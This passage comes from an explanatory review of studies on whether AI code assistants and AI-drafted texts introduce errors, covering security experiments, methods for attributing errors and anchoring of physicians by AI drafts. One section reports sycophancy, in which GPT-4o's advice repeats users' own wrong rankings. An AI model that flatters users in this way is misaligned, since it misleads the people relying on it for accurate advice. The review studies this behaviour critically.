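Uneven exclusions also weaken the comparison between the groups, because they may have left the groups less similar than they were originally. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 people for using the wrong tools, 14 of them from the free Gemini group and 7 from the group without AI. They also scored only programs that worked, which removed another 12 people from the free group and 3 from the paid group.

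*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 44 professional developers used security APIs, the ready-made functions that programmers call to set up encrypted connections or logins. Each developer did two tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop program read the number of unread messages in someone's Gmail account, with that person's permission. The researchers told participants that they would assess the code's security.

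Nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task. In the connection task, every developer forgot to check that the name on the server's certificate matched the server they meant to reach. Without that check, an attacker with a valid certificate for some other site can impersonate the server. Outdated or unspecified encryption standards were almost as common, in 18 of 22 programs with Copilot and 19 of 22 without. Copilot had no significant effect on any type of mistake, but the experiment could hardly have detected an effect on a mistake that everyone made.

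Copilot helped people write working programs. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 in an average of 62 minutes without it. None of these programs was fully secure, so Copilot doubled the number of working programs with security flaws without making any individual program less secure. A program has to run before it can expose anyone's email, so comparing only the share of programs with flaws would miss this effect.

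These two experiments give weaker support to Perry and colleagues' finding about confidence. In Jost and colleagues' study, developers' average ratings of their own security were 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, three developers without Copilot admitted that their connection was insecure, compared with one developer with Copilot. In the Gmail task, five without Copilot and two with it did so. The differences are all in the same direction, but they are small, and Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings. Most people were also overconfident without an assistant.

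### Asking for security

Although participants in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment knew that security counted, only seven mentioned it to Copilot, and five of them copied a phrase from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer was code that accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, Copilot corrected the mistake. The other developer asked for a security review, got sensible advice and finished the task without following it.

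The researchers went back to 38 saved conversations and added one request to each, asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42%. In the Gmail task it recommended storing passwords and access tokens more safely, but it didn't mention three of the missing protections. A single request can therefore remove some flaws with little effort, at least in a simple task, but it won't help with flaws that the model doesn't recognise.

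Repeatedly asking a model to revise code can also make the code less secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure pieces of code and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row, with no person checking in between. Critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Over the whole experiment, requests for new features led to 158 flaws and requests for better security led to 38. Some of those 38 came from extra layers of encryption or checking that the model had added. Developers would normally look at the code between rounds, so this is close to a worst case, though people who let a tool revise code unattended may come near it.

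### From writing to review

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) suggest why people who know about security don't ask assistants for it. They interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them program with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their account, assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. A developer writing a function by hand has to decide where each piece of data comes from, and may think about security in the process. With an assistant, the developer describes what the function should do and thinks about security later, if at all, when the code already works and there may be pressure to move on.

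The tasks did not mention security, although the interview just before had been almost entirely about it. According to the paper's main account, none of the 14 developers asked for security in their first prompt, but another passage puts the number who didn't at 12. Two developers found a problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed, while reviewing a function for updating user profiles, that it took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile by changing a number. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and Gemini raised a type of attack that the developer had not thought of. The first developer had less experience than some who missed such problems.

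Bappy and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, and they did not observe the developers before those developers had assistants. The idea that security thinking has moved is based on what developers remember and what they failed to do in a short session. Developers without an assistant might also have ignored security if the task didn't mention it. One participant admitted he was satisfied with code that he wouldn't accept in his actual job.

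Still, the sessions are a useful check on developers' self-reports. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024, who generally mistrusted AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check a colleague's code. Several of Bappy and colleagues' participants likewise compared the assistant to a junior colleague whose work needs review, but in the sessions most of them did not review its code for security.

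### Why the experiments disagree

Chance may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because Perry and colleagues' control arm was small, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Their pooled odds ratio was 0.53, meaning the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant. Their published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 1.02. Jost and colleagues' odds ratios were 1.31 for free Gemini (interval 0.88 to 1.93) and 1.54 for paid Gemini (interval 1.06 to 2.25 before correction for multiple comparisons). The comparison is rough because the two teams scored security differently. But the intervals hardly overlap, and Jost and colleagues' results make it unlikely that Gemini did serious harm on their task.

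Better models could account for some of the gap. SQL injection was more common with Codex than without it in one experiment, but less common with Gemini than without it in the other. The safe way to write an SQL command is well known, and a newer model may be more likely to use it. But Jost and colleagues also used a different programming language and told people to pay attention to security. Neither team ran the same tasks with an old and a new model, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effects of the other differences.

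The choice of task matters at least as much. An assistant can only change the outcome if people sometimes get the task right and sometimes wrong. Jost and colleagues' developers had mixed results on password storage, but not on protection against forged requests. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in C, as did Sandoval and colleagues in *Lost at C*, an earlier experiment with students. Jost and colleagues cite another experiment, by Asare and colleagues, in which access to Copilot was associated with more secure C code on a harder problem but made no difference on an easier one. An average over the tasks a team happened to choose can't show whether assistants make code insecure in general.

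Telling people to think about security might help both groups equally, or it might help those with an assistant more if they pass the instruction on to it, which Mousavi and colleagues' participants mostly did not do. Differences in experience between students and professionals would also affect both groups' scores, so they could explain the disagreement only if experienced people also use assistants differently.

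The newer studies found no significant difference, but assistants could still make code less secure. Jost and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect and then scored only 138 of the 159 programs, so they could have missed a small effect in either direction. Small effects matter when millions of programmers use the same tools.

### Flaws in real projects

Studies of public code avoid artificial tasks but have trouble finding a fair comparison. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected 7,703 files from the code-sharing site GitHub that were explicitly labelled as the work of an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. An automatic scanner found no recognised type of flaw in 87.9% of them. Python files had flaws about twice as often as JavaScript files. The study has no human-written files for comparison, so its flaw rate of about 12% could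 be higher or lower than usual. Scanners also miss many flaws and report some that aren't there.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers more than 6,000 GitHub projects and five AI assistants. It identifies AI-written changes from the records programmers leave with each change, then works out which problems each one introduced or fixed. This lets researchers trace a flaw to a particular AI-written change and follow it over time. However, the study compares the code with the same code before the change, and a human programmer making the same change might have introduced the same flaw. It also leaves out changes without a visible AI label, and programmers who label their AI code may differ from those who don't.

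The results are less uniform when AI code is compared with human-written code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared over 500,000 Python and Java samples from human developers and three models, and found more high-risk flaws in the AI code. But they examined the models' output before any developer could reject or correct it. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared probable AI code that developers had accepted into real projects with matched human-written code, and found that the security differences depended on the programming language. Developers filtering out some of the worst code could explain why the results differ, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

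Even when AI and human code are matched, they may not do the same job. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that studies of public projects generally don't compare each piece of AI code with a human version of the same function. This is a serious problem because programmers don't choose at random which tasks to give to AI. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, AI code was mostly in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. AI code could therefore look safer than it is because it is used for lower-risk tasks.

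*AI Code in the Wild* used a detector to separate AI code from human code, so some of its labels will be wrong. It found certain types of flaw more often in the AI code, and nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects. It also found that AI-introduced flaws lasted longer and spread to more files where review was shallow. Projects with shallow review may be careless in other ways too, so better review might not remove the whole difference. The repeated passages also suggest that the same model can give the same flaw to thousands of programmers who will never see each other's code, a risk that an experiment with 47 or 159 people can't measure.

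## Telling AI-origin errors from human-origin errors

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) describe a second-year student who handed in a function that exactly matched a suggestion from Codex. The function wrote the description of a shopping-list item into a block of memory without checking that it would fit, so a long description could overwrite whatever came next. Because the code matched the suggestion, the flaw counts as an AI-origin error. But students who did the same task without an assistant often made the same kind of mistake. The researchers found 16 such flaws in the 21 versions of this function that compiled into a program, so the student might well have made the mistake without Codex.

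Provenance attribution means finding where an error first appeared, which researchers do with logs, recordings or text matching. Causal attribution means determining whether the error would have occurred without the AI, which requires a comparison with people who worked without it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) defines causation in this second way. In its example, a clinician uses AI image reading and wrongly concludes that a patient doesn't have cancer. The AI caused the miss if she would have found the cancer on her own, but not if she would have missed it anyway, even if the wrong reading came from the AI.

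An AI can also cause an error it didn't make, as when it writes the wrong drug name and someone replaces that with another wrong name. A company improving its model mostly needs to know which errors come from the model. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs to know whether using it will lead to more errors in the hospital's records.

### The shopping-list experiment

Sandoval and colleagues addressed both questions in one experiment. They randomly assigned 105 students to work with or without an AI assistant, and 58 of them, 29 in each group, completed code that the researchers could analyse. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and often create security flaws by mismanaging it. The program stored the shopping list as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next.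 The assistant ran on code-cushman-001, a fast version of Codex, and showed its suggestions in grey text that students could accept or type over.

The researchers also had Codex models write 30 solutions with no student involved. For each function, the model got up to ten attempts to produce code that compiled, and the researchers kept the first version that did. Three of the researchers then read the students' code together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the flaws. This took them 22 hours, so they checked only five of the fully automatic solutions.

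| | No assistant | With assistant | Fully automatic (5 solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 139 | 204 | 49 |
| Severe flaws in them | 290 | 451 | 99 |
| Severe flaws per function | 2.09 | 2.21 | 2.02 |

Students with the assistant produced severe flaws at a slightly higher rate per function than students without it, but at a lower rate per line of code. In functions that passed some basic tests, their average rate per line was 22% lower.

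Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test because the lack of a significant difference wouldn't show that the assistant was safe. Medical researchers use this kind of test to check that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. The starting assumption is that the assisted group is more than 10% worse, and the researchers check whether the data are good enough to reject it. The 10% is relative, so if the control group had 10 severe flaws per 100 lines, they would look for evidence that the assisted group had fewer than 11.

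The result was significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and just missed significance for functions that passed the tests (p = 0.06). Sandoval and colleagues took the 10% margin from medicine and acknowledge that security researchers have not agreed on one. Their conclusion that language models "do not introduce new security risks" is too broad for a study of one task, 58 students and a model from 2022. Almost half of those who signed up dropped out, which could have made the groups less alike.

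As in Mousavi and colleagues' Gmail task, the rates also hide a difference in quantity. Among functions that compiled, those from students with the assistant contained 451 severe flaws, compared with 290 in the control group. The assistant may have caused some of the extra flaws just by helping students finish more functions.

### Matching suggestions to the finished code

To find out where the flaws came from, the researchers logged which suggestions each student accepted. A program then searched the student's final file for each accepted suggestion, from newest to oldest. It looked first for an exact copy and, if there was none, for a passage within a normalised edit distance of 50%. Edit distance is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, and normalising divides that number by the length of the text. A 100-character suggestion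 could therefore need about 50 changes and still count as a match.

The program coloured the code by source and showed the original suggestion when a researcher pointed at a matching passage. The researchers used it to examine all 564 flaws they had found in the assisted students' code and decide where each came from.

| | Written by the student | Accepted unchanged | Accepted and modified |
|---|---|---|---|
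| Share of lines | 60% | 16% | 18% |
| Share of flaws | 63% | 16% | 20% |
| Share of flaws ÷ share of lines | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Per line, code from all three sources had about the same number of flaws. Students introduced 63% of the flaws, but they also wrote 60% of the code, so their larger share doesn't show that they were worse programmers than Codex. The line shares add up to only 94%, but even if all the missing lines came from students, or all from Codex, the flaw rates for student and AI code would stay within about 17% of each other.

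Sandoval and colleagues think the rates are similar because a model predicts a likely continuation of the code it is given, so its output tends to be about as good as its input. The rates may also be similar because students rejected some of the worse suggestions. Codex was the source of 36% of the flaws in the finished code, but that figure doesn't measure what share of Codex's flaws survived.

### Where tracing fails

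The researchers also tracked one kind of flaw in more detail. When a student's function adds an item to the list, it receives the memory address of the item's name. The safe method is to copy the name, but many students stored only the address. If another part of the program later frees that memory for something else, the list will point to the wrong data, a flaw programmers call "use after free."

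Twenty-four students who had the assistant had this flaw in their final code. To find where it first appeared, a script searched the logged suggestions and the copies of each student's file that the system had saved every 60 seconds. The flaw first appeared in a suggestion for 17 students and in their own code for the other seven. Codex then suggested the same flaw to five of those seven, and four of the five accepted at least one suggestion that contained it.

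This kind of loop makes it hard to say who made the error. A student might store the address in the function that adds an item, and Codex might then suggest doing the same in the function that updates one. Codex also suggested this flaw to students who hadn't yet made it, so it might have done so here without the student's example. The second flaw is an AI-origin error if researchers count every occurrence separately, but a human-origin error if they count each kind of mistake once, so they should choose one way of counting in advance.

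The 24 students accepted 53 suggestions that contained the flaw, and their final files also contained it 53 times. These equal totals don't mean that every accepted flaw survived, because one student accepted five and ended up with three, while another accepted none and still had three.

Tracing also misses ideas that people read and then type themselves. One student was shown the flaw in a single suggestion and didn't accept it, but the final code contained the flaw twice. The student may have picked up the idea from the suggestion or been about to write the same thing anyway. The program would treat the code as the student's own because it checked only accepted suggestions.

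Omissions are hard to attribute because there is no text to match. The most common flaw in all the groups was a missing check that an address pointed to anything. If a student writes the first half of a function, accepts the second half from Codex, and neither half contains the check, it is unclear which of them left it out. It might be reasonable to attribute the error to the source of the line that needed the check, but that line may have been written to rely on an earlier check.

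Someone can also introduce a flaw while editing good AI code. Suppose Codex suggests a command that limits how much text the program will write, and the student replaces it with a shorter command that has no limit. The passage would still closely match the suggestion, so the matching program would classify it as modified AI code, although the student introduced the flaw. Sandoval and colleagues could catch such cases because they compared each flaw with the original suggestion. A study that relied on the matching program alone would attribute these flaws to the AI.

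Even tracing every error to its source wouldn't show which ones the assistant caused. In the function that adds an item, the researchers found 19 use-after-free flaws in the 20 versions from the control group that compiled (0.95 per version) and 30 in 26 versions from the assisted group (1.15 per version). Most assisted students who had the flaw first saw it in a suggestion, but the control group's rate suggests that many would have made the same mistake without the assistant.

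### Errors that come back as advice

Conversations with chatbots can produce similar loops. Models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested how this affects people's mistakes. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items in imagined survival situations on their own, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, and then submitted final ones. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts.

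Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.21 items that did not belong, according to the experts. For each additional wrong item in someone's ranking, GPT-4o's advice contained about 0.26 more wrong items on average. The final rankings were less accurate when the advice repeated a larger share of the person's own mistakes.

Some of this overlap might have occurred without sycophancy, since a model trained on human writing may rate the same items as useful that people do. Koyuturk and colleagues don't report what GPT-4o recommended without a user's ranking, so it is hard to tell how much of the overlap was copied. They also point out that a model may repeat an item just because it has already appeared in the conversation.

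Between the second and third of the four tasks, all participants watched a video about AI and sycophancy. About half then learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. The others got general advice on writing prompts. The first group's training did not significantly reduce the share of people's errors that came back in the advice, though GPT-4o became less likely to put those errors in the same positions. The researchers call their results preliminary.

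A wrong item that someone listed before talking to GPT-4o is a human-origin error, even if GPT-4o later recommended it. A researcher who had only the advice and the final ranking would wrongly call it an AI-origin error. This experiment can't show whether the AI caused the error to survive, because it had no group that reconsidered its rankings without an AI. Without the AI, the person might have dropped the item after thinking again, or might have kept it.

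### What a control arm can show

A control arm can answer part of the causal question without any tracing. Imagine that each person could do a task twice, once with the AI and once without it, with no memory of the other attempt. There would be four possible results:

| | Error without AI | No error without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error with AI | Error either way | Error caused by the AI |
| No error with AI | Error prevented by the AI | No error either way |

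In reality each person does the task only once. An experiment can estimate p1, the share of people who make the error with the AI, and p0, the share who make it without. The people in p1 are those who would make the error either way plus those in whom the AI causes it. The people in p0 are those who would make it either way plus those in whom the AI prevents it. Subtracting one from the other removes the people who would make the error either way:

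p1 − p0 = caused − prevented

An experiment therefore shows the difference between caused and prevented errors, but not the size of either. It does put limits on them. Since the prevented share can't be less than zero, the caused share must be at least p1 − p0, and it can't be less than zero either. It also can't be more than p1, because everyone in whom the AI causes an error makes one with the AI. Nor can it be more than 1 − p0, because all of these people would have avoided the error without the AI. Putting this together:

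max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ caused ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) show that these limits cannot be tightened without further assumptions. If the AI never prevents an error, the caused share is exactly p1 − p0. That is a strong assumption for most AI tools, since they often supply facts their users don't know.

In Perry and colleagues' database task, 36% of people with an assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without. Before allowing for sampling error, this means that access to the assistant caused the flaw in between 29% and 36% of participants. The lower limit is the difference between the two rates. The upper limit is the assisted rate, since that is less than the 93% of unassisted participants who avoided the flaw. Access to the assistant prevented the flaw in at most 7% of participants. At least 80% of the assisted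 participants whose code had the flaw would have avoided it without the assistant.

Sampling error makes these limits much less certain, because they come from only 12 people out of 33 and one out of 14. By a standard method for small samples, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 47 percentage points. If the correct control figure is three people out of 14, as the paper's results table indicates, the lower limit falls from 29% to 15%. The calculation also counts answers the raters couldn't classify as free of the flaw, and these made up more than a quarter of the answers in each group.

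The same reasoning can apply to a single case, such as a lawsuit over one mistake. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is p1 divided by p0. In the database task the relative risk is about 5, so the probability that the assistant caused a given flaw is at least 80%. If the relative risk were 1.2, the lower limit would be only 17%. The true probability could still be much higher, so a low limit doesn't show that the AI probably wasn't to blame.

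Comparing people who have an AI assistant with a control group measures the effect of having access to the assistant, not of any particular suggestion. An assistant might cause a flaw by suggesting it, or because people who have an assistant don't look up the safe method, and the comparison can't separate these two effects.

### When the totals are equal

An AI can make a difference even if the error rate is the same with and without it, because it may cause some errors and prevent as many others. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website that tests two versions of a page and finds that half the visitors to each version click. The change might affect nobody, or it might make half the visitors click who otherwise wouldn't have and stop the other half from clicking.

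Suppose 50% of people make an error with an AI and 50% make it without one. The formula gives a caused share of anywhere from 0% to 50%, and the prevented share must be the same size. The true caused share is unlikely to be 50%, because the AI would then have to prevent the error in everyone who would have made it and cause it in everyone else. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that the limits are reached only under extreme conditions, and that randomisation can't narrow them because it doesn't show what the same person would have done in the other group.

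Researchers can narrow the range if they know something relevant about the participants beforehand. In this invented case, half the participants are experienced and half are not:

| | Error without AI | Error with AI | Caused by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 20% | 50% | 30% to 50% |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 50% | 0% to 20% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 15% to 35% |

The overall error rate doesn't change, but the AI must have caused at least 15% of people to make errors. An employer who saw this table might give the tool only to inexperienced staff, but the bottom row's error rates alone would give them no reason to.

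A tool can cause new errors while reducing the total, as in Skitka's flight task. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studied systems that narrow a person's choice to a short list of answers. If the right answer is missing from the list, someone who would have been right alone can end up wrong. Using data from two experiments with people, the paper found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm. Whether fewer errors overall justify a few new ones depends on what the errors are, since most people would accept some new typing mistakes to prevent wrong drug doses.

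In Schemmer and colleagues' method, people answer once before they see the AI's advice and again afterward. This comes closer to showing how the same person answers with and without the advice. If the first answer is right and the final one is wrong, the advice probably caused the error. But answering first may change how people treat the advice.

### Logs, recordings and detectors

Researchers who want to trace errors in everyday work have several methods, and only the control arm addresses causation directly.

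| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke log | What someone typed, pasted or deleted, and in what order | Whether they were typing out something they had read |
| Saved AI conversations | Whether the AI showed an error before it appeared in the work | AI tools outside the log |
| Screen recording coded by raters | The likely source, including websites and retyped suggestions | What the person was thinking |
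| Version control record | Which account saved a change, and any AI help that it declares | Undeclared AI help |
| AI-text detector | Whether a passage resembles AI output | Who introduced an error within the passage |
| Control arm | The difference in error rates with and without the AI | Which individual errors the AI caused |

Sandoval and colleagues wanted to record every keystroke, but their software could only save a copy of the file every minute. A keystroke log would have shown whether a student started typing a flawed line before or after the same line appeared in a suggestion. It would have helped less with students who had another AI tool open on a second screen.

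Logging is easier now that many developers work with coding agents, AI systems that can edit files and run commands. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including users' requests, the agents' answers and the changes to files. The sessions came from SpecStory, which exports conversations with agents as timestamped files, and Entire.io, which logs developers' command-line sessions with agents.

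*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from open-source developers, uses such logs to identify who wrote the code that developers saved to their projects. Agents wrote virtually all of it in 41% of sessions, and people wrote all of it in 25%. Only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into the saved versions. That figure includes both good and bad code, so it is weak evidence of how many errors survived. Agent-written code introduced more security flaws than human-written code, but a log can't show what the developers would have written themselves. The developers also chose to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

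Without a log, even the person who did the work may not know which parts came from an AI. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling AI-generated code from their own. One was annoyed when the AI's changes got mixed up with unsaved code, because they were hard to separate later. Researchers who ask people afterwards where a mistake came from shouldn't put much weight on the answer.

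Screen recordings can fill some of the gaps in a log. In Perry and colleagues' study, two researchers watched every recording and marked each mistake as involving the AI, the internet, the user or some combination. They linked the AI to SQL injection flaws in 30% of the assisted participants; another 6% had such flaws with no AI involvement found. The 30% is close to the lower limit from the control arm, but the two figures measure different things and needn't agree. The researchers admit that this coding is partly subjective and takes expertise. It would also take too long to be practical for thousands of projects.

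Version control systems such as Git record every saved change, called a commit, along with the account that made it. Some AI tools add a line to the commit naming themselves as co-author. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) used these lines and developers' own statements to label changes as human or AI work. A check found only three missed cases of AI authorship, a rate of 2.0%. But the method depends on a developer or tool declaring the AI's help, so the paper treats its count of AI-written changes as a minimum.

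These records can miss most of the work AI did. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models translated a mathematical proof into code that a computer can check. Models wrote all of the code, but only 788 of the 2,778 commits (28.4%) carried any sign of it. In the early stages, agents running on the researchers' own computers had saved their work under the owners' names. Other projects may keep better or worse records, but a missing AI label is poor evidence that a person wrote something.

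Git can also show which commit last changed a line, and researchers often use this to find who introduced a bug. *Between the Commits* notes that this method can blame a commit that only changed the layout. If an agent writes a flawed line and a developer later adjusts its spacing, the flaw may appear to be the developer's. Following the whole history of each block of code, as that study did, reduces the problem, but it won't help if nobody recorded that an AI wrote the first version.

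Detectors try to recognise AI work from its style, without a record of what produced it. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a program to tell which of five coding agents had submitted a proposed change to a project, using 41 features such as the length of commit messages and the number of comments in the code. The program scored 97.2% on F1, a measure lowered by both wrong labels and missed cases, but it chose only between agents. According to *AgenTag* (2026), earlier work had not established that such methods can tell AI changes from human ones, or that they recognise an agent's style rather than just picking up explicit labels such as "Generated with".

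A detector's mistakes also distort any comparison that depends on it. For example, a set of 1,000 files might be half AI-written and half human-written, with flaws in 12% of the AI files and 6% of the human ones. If a detector mislabels 20% of each group, the files it labels as AI will have a flaw rate of 10.8%, and those it labels as human will have a rate of 7.2%. The AI files are twice as likely to have a flaw, but they will seem only 1.5 times as likely. Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates for the kind of work they're studying, but rates measured on one type of text or one generation of models may not hold for another.

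Even a perfect AI-text detector would identify only the source of a passage's wording, which may not be the source of its mistakes. If a doctor writes the wrong date in a letter and asks an AI to improve the style, every sentence in the result may be the AI's, but the wrong date is still the doctor's. Some mistakes give stronger clues to their origin, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, which people seldom invent by accident. To trace an ordinary wrong date, a researcher would need to see the doctor's original draft.

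## Revising flawed AI drafts in writing and analysis

Programmers can test code by running it, but someone has to find the mistakes in an AI-drafted letter or market report by reading it, and people usually edit as they read. A mistake may survive because the editor never questions it. Even a mistake the editor replaces may survive in part, because the draft influences the replacement. This effect is called anchoring.

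### How a draft anchors its editor

Suppose an AI drafts a report on why a firm is losing customers and says that 40% of those who left did so because of price. A careful reader of the firm's interviews with former customers would put the figure at about 60%, though the answers are vague enough to leave room for judgement. An analyst checks the draft against the interviews and changes the figure to 52%.

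She may have adjusted the draft's 40% too little. People who start from a given number often move away from it only until they reach one that seems reasonable. If the interviews could support anything from 52% to 68%, she reaches 52% first when she starts from 40%, but would have reached 68% first if the draft had said 80%.

The draft may also have changed what she noticed. Once she has read that price was a minor reason, complaints about poor service stand out and she skims some of those about price. She can then sincerely believe the 52% figure, because the evidence she remembers supports it.

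Effort also affects which errors get fixed. Changing one number takes a second, but reconsidering the draft's recommendation to improve customer service would mean rewriting two pages, so she leaves the recommendation in. Editing a whole text can take longer than writing it, as Dartmouth reported for replies to patients, but each small change still seems like less work than starting again.

An analyst who simply accepts the draft, by contrast, leaves the 40% in place because she never checks it. A reminder to check might help her, but it would do little for the analyst who wrote 52%, because she had already checked. The second analyst's mistake is also harder to detect, since a log of her edits would show that she corrected the figure.

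### Measuring the pull

If people give their own estimate before they see the AI's, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

An analyst who first estimates 60%, then sees a draft that says 80% and settles on 68%, has moved 8 of a possible 20 points, which gives the draft a weight of 0.4. The weight is 0 if the analyst ignores the draft and 1 if they adopt its figure. It doesn't measure whether moving was wise, because if 80% was right, the analyst should have moved further. The weight is also undefined when the draft agrees with the first estimate, and it can't be calculated for people who start from a draft and never make their own estimate.

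The anchoring index needs no first estimate. Researchers randomly give each person one of two versions of a draft, with a low value or a high one, and compare the average final answers:

anchoring index = (average final with high draft − average final with low draft) / (high draft − low draft)

Suppose analysts given a draft estimate of 40% give a final estimate of 52% on average, and those given a draft estimate of 80% give a final estimate of 68%. The drafts are 40 points apart and the final estimates are 16 points apart, so the index is 16 ÷ 40, or 0.4. It would be 0 if the draft made no difference, and 1 if the final estimates were as far apart as the drafts.

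An average can hide plain acceptance, though. Two firms could get these results in quite different ways:

| | Draft says 40% | Draft says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A: every analyst moves part of the way | All write 52% | All write 68% |
| Firm B: 40% of analysts copy the draft, the rest ignore it and write 60% | Average 52% | Average 68% |

Both firms have an index of 0.4, but the drafts anchor nobody in Firm B. The average weight of advice can hide the same difference. Researchers can tell the firms apart only by looking at individual answers. A cluster exactly at the draft's value suggests acceptance, and answers in between suggest anchoring.

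The index also can't show which draft shifted people's answers, so it helps to include a group that works without a draft. If that group averages 60%, the low draft lowered the average by 8 points and the high draft raised it by 8. If it averages 52%, the low draft had no average effect and the high draft raised the average by 16 points.

Many errors in text aren't numerical, so researchers can score a draft 1 if it contains the error and 0 if it doesn't. If a false claim appears in 30% of reports finished from drafts that contained it and 5% of reports finished from drafts that didn't, the index is 0.25. This is the same subtraction as p1 − p0 with a control arm, except that the comparison group edits a correct draft instead of working without AI.

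### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors correct AI-drafted replies in a 2025 experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites took part, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the paper. In a simulation, each physician reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one draft misspelled the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

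At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each erroneous draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. The draft may have anchored their view of the case, or they may have improved a sentence without thinking about the medicine.

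The experiment had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show how often the drafts caused these errors. That probably varies by type of error. A physician who writes a drug's name herself is unlikely to misspell it exactly as the draft did, but she might well give outdated vaccine advice from memory.

In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 15 thought they were safe to use and 14 thought they were accurate. Some of this praise is reasonable, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of the four errors. The safety ratings are harder to defend, because only one physician corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a patient a flawed reply. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. That explanation fits the research on rare errors,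 but the experiment didn't test it, because every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts.

Physicians in the simulation had to deal with every draft, but in real inboxes they often ignore them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that, overall, they used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. The survival rate in practice may therefore be well below two-thirds.

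Other studies compare edited drafts with replies that physicians wrote themselves. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Chen and colleagues, who had six radiation oncologists answer invented messages from cancer patients, both on their own and with GPT-4's help. According to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, 58% of GPT-4's messages were acceptable without editing and 7% would have been unsafe. GPT-4 explained more than the oncologists did but gave fewer direct instructions. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the replies oncologists wrote with its help were longer than those they wrote alone and often kept its educational content.

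The drafts therefore seem to have influenced what the oncologists told patients, even after editing. But extra explanation isn't an error, and the oncologists may have kept it because they thought it was useful. Hu and colleagues also class the study as non-randomized, so the two sets of replies could have differed for reasons other than the drafts.

People may keep some parts of a draft more readily than others. In another study from the review, Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies to real patients. Physicians with access to AI drafts sent significantly longer replies. In the examples, they kept the draft's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest. A draft can evidently influence tone strongly while having little influence on medical content.

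### Describing videos

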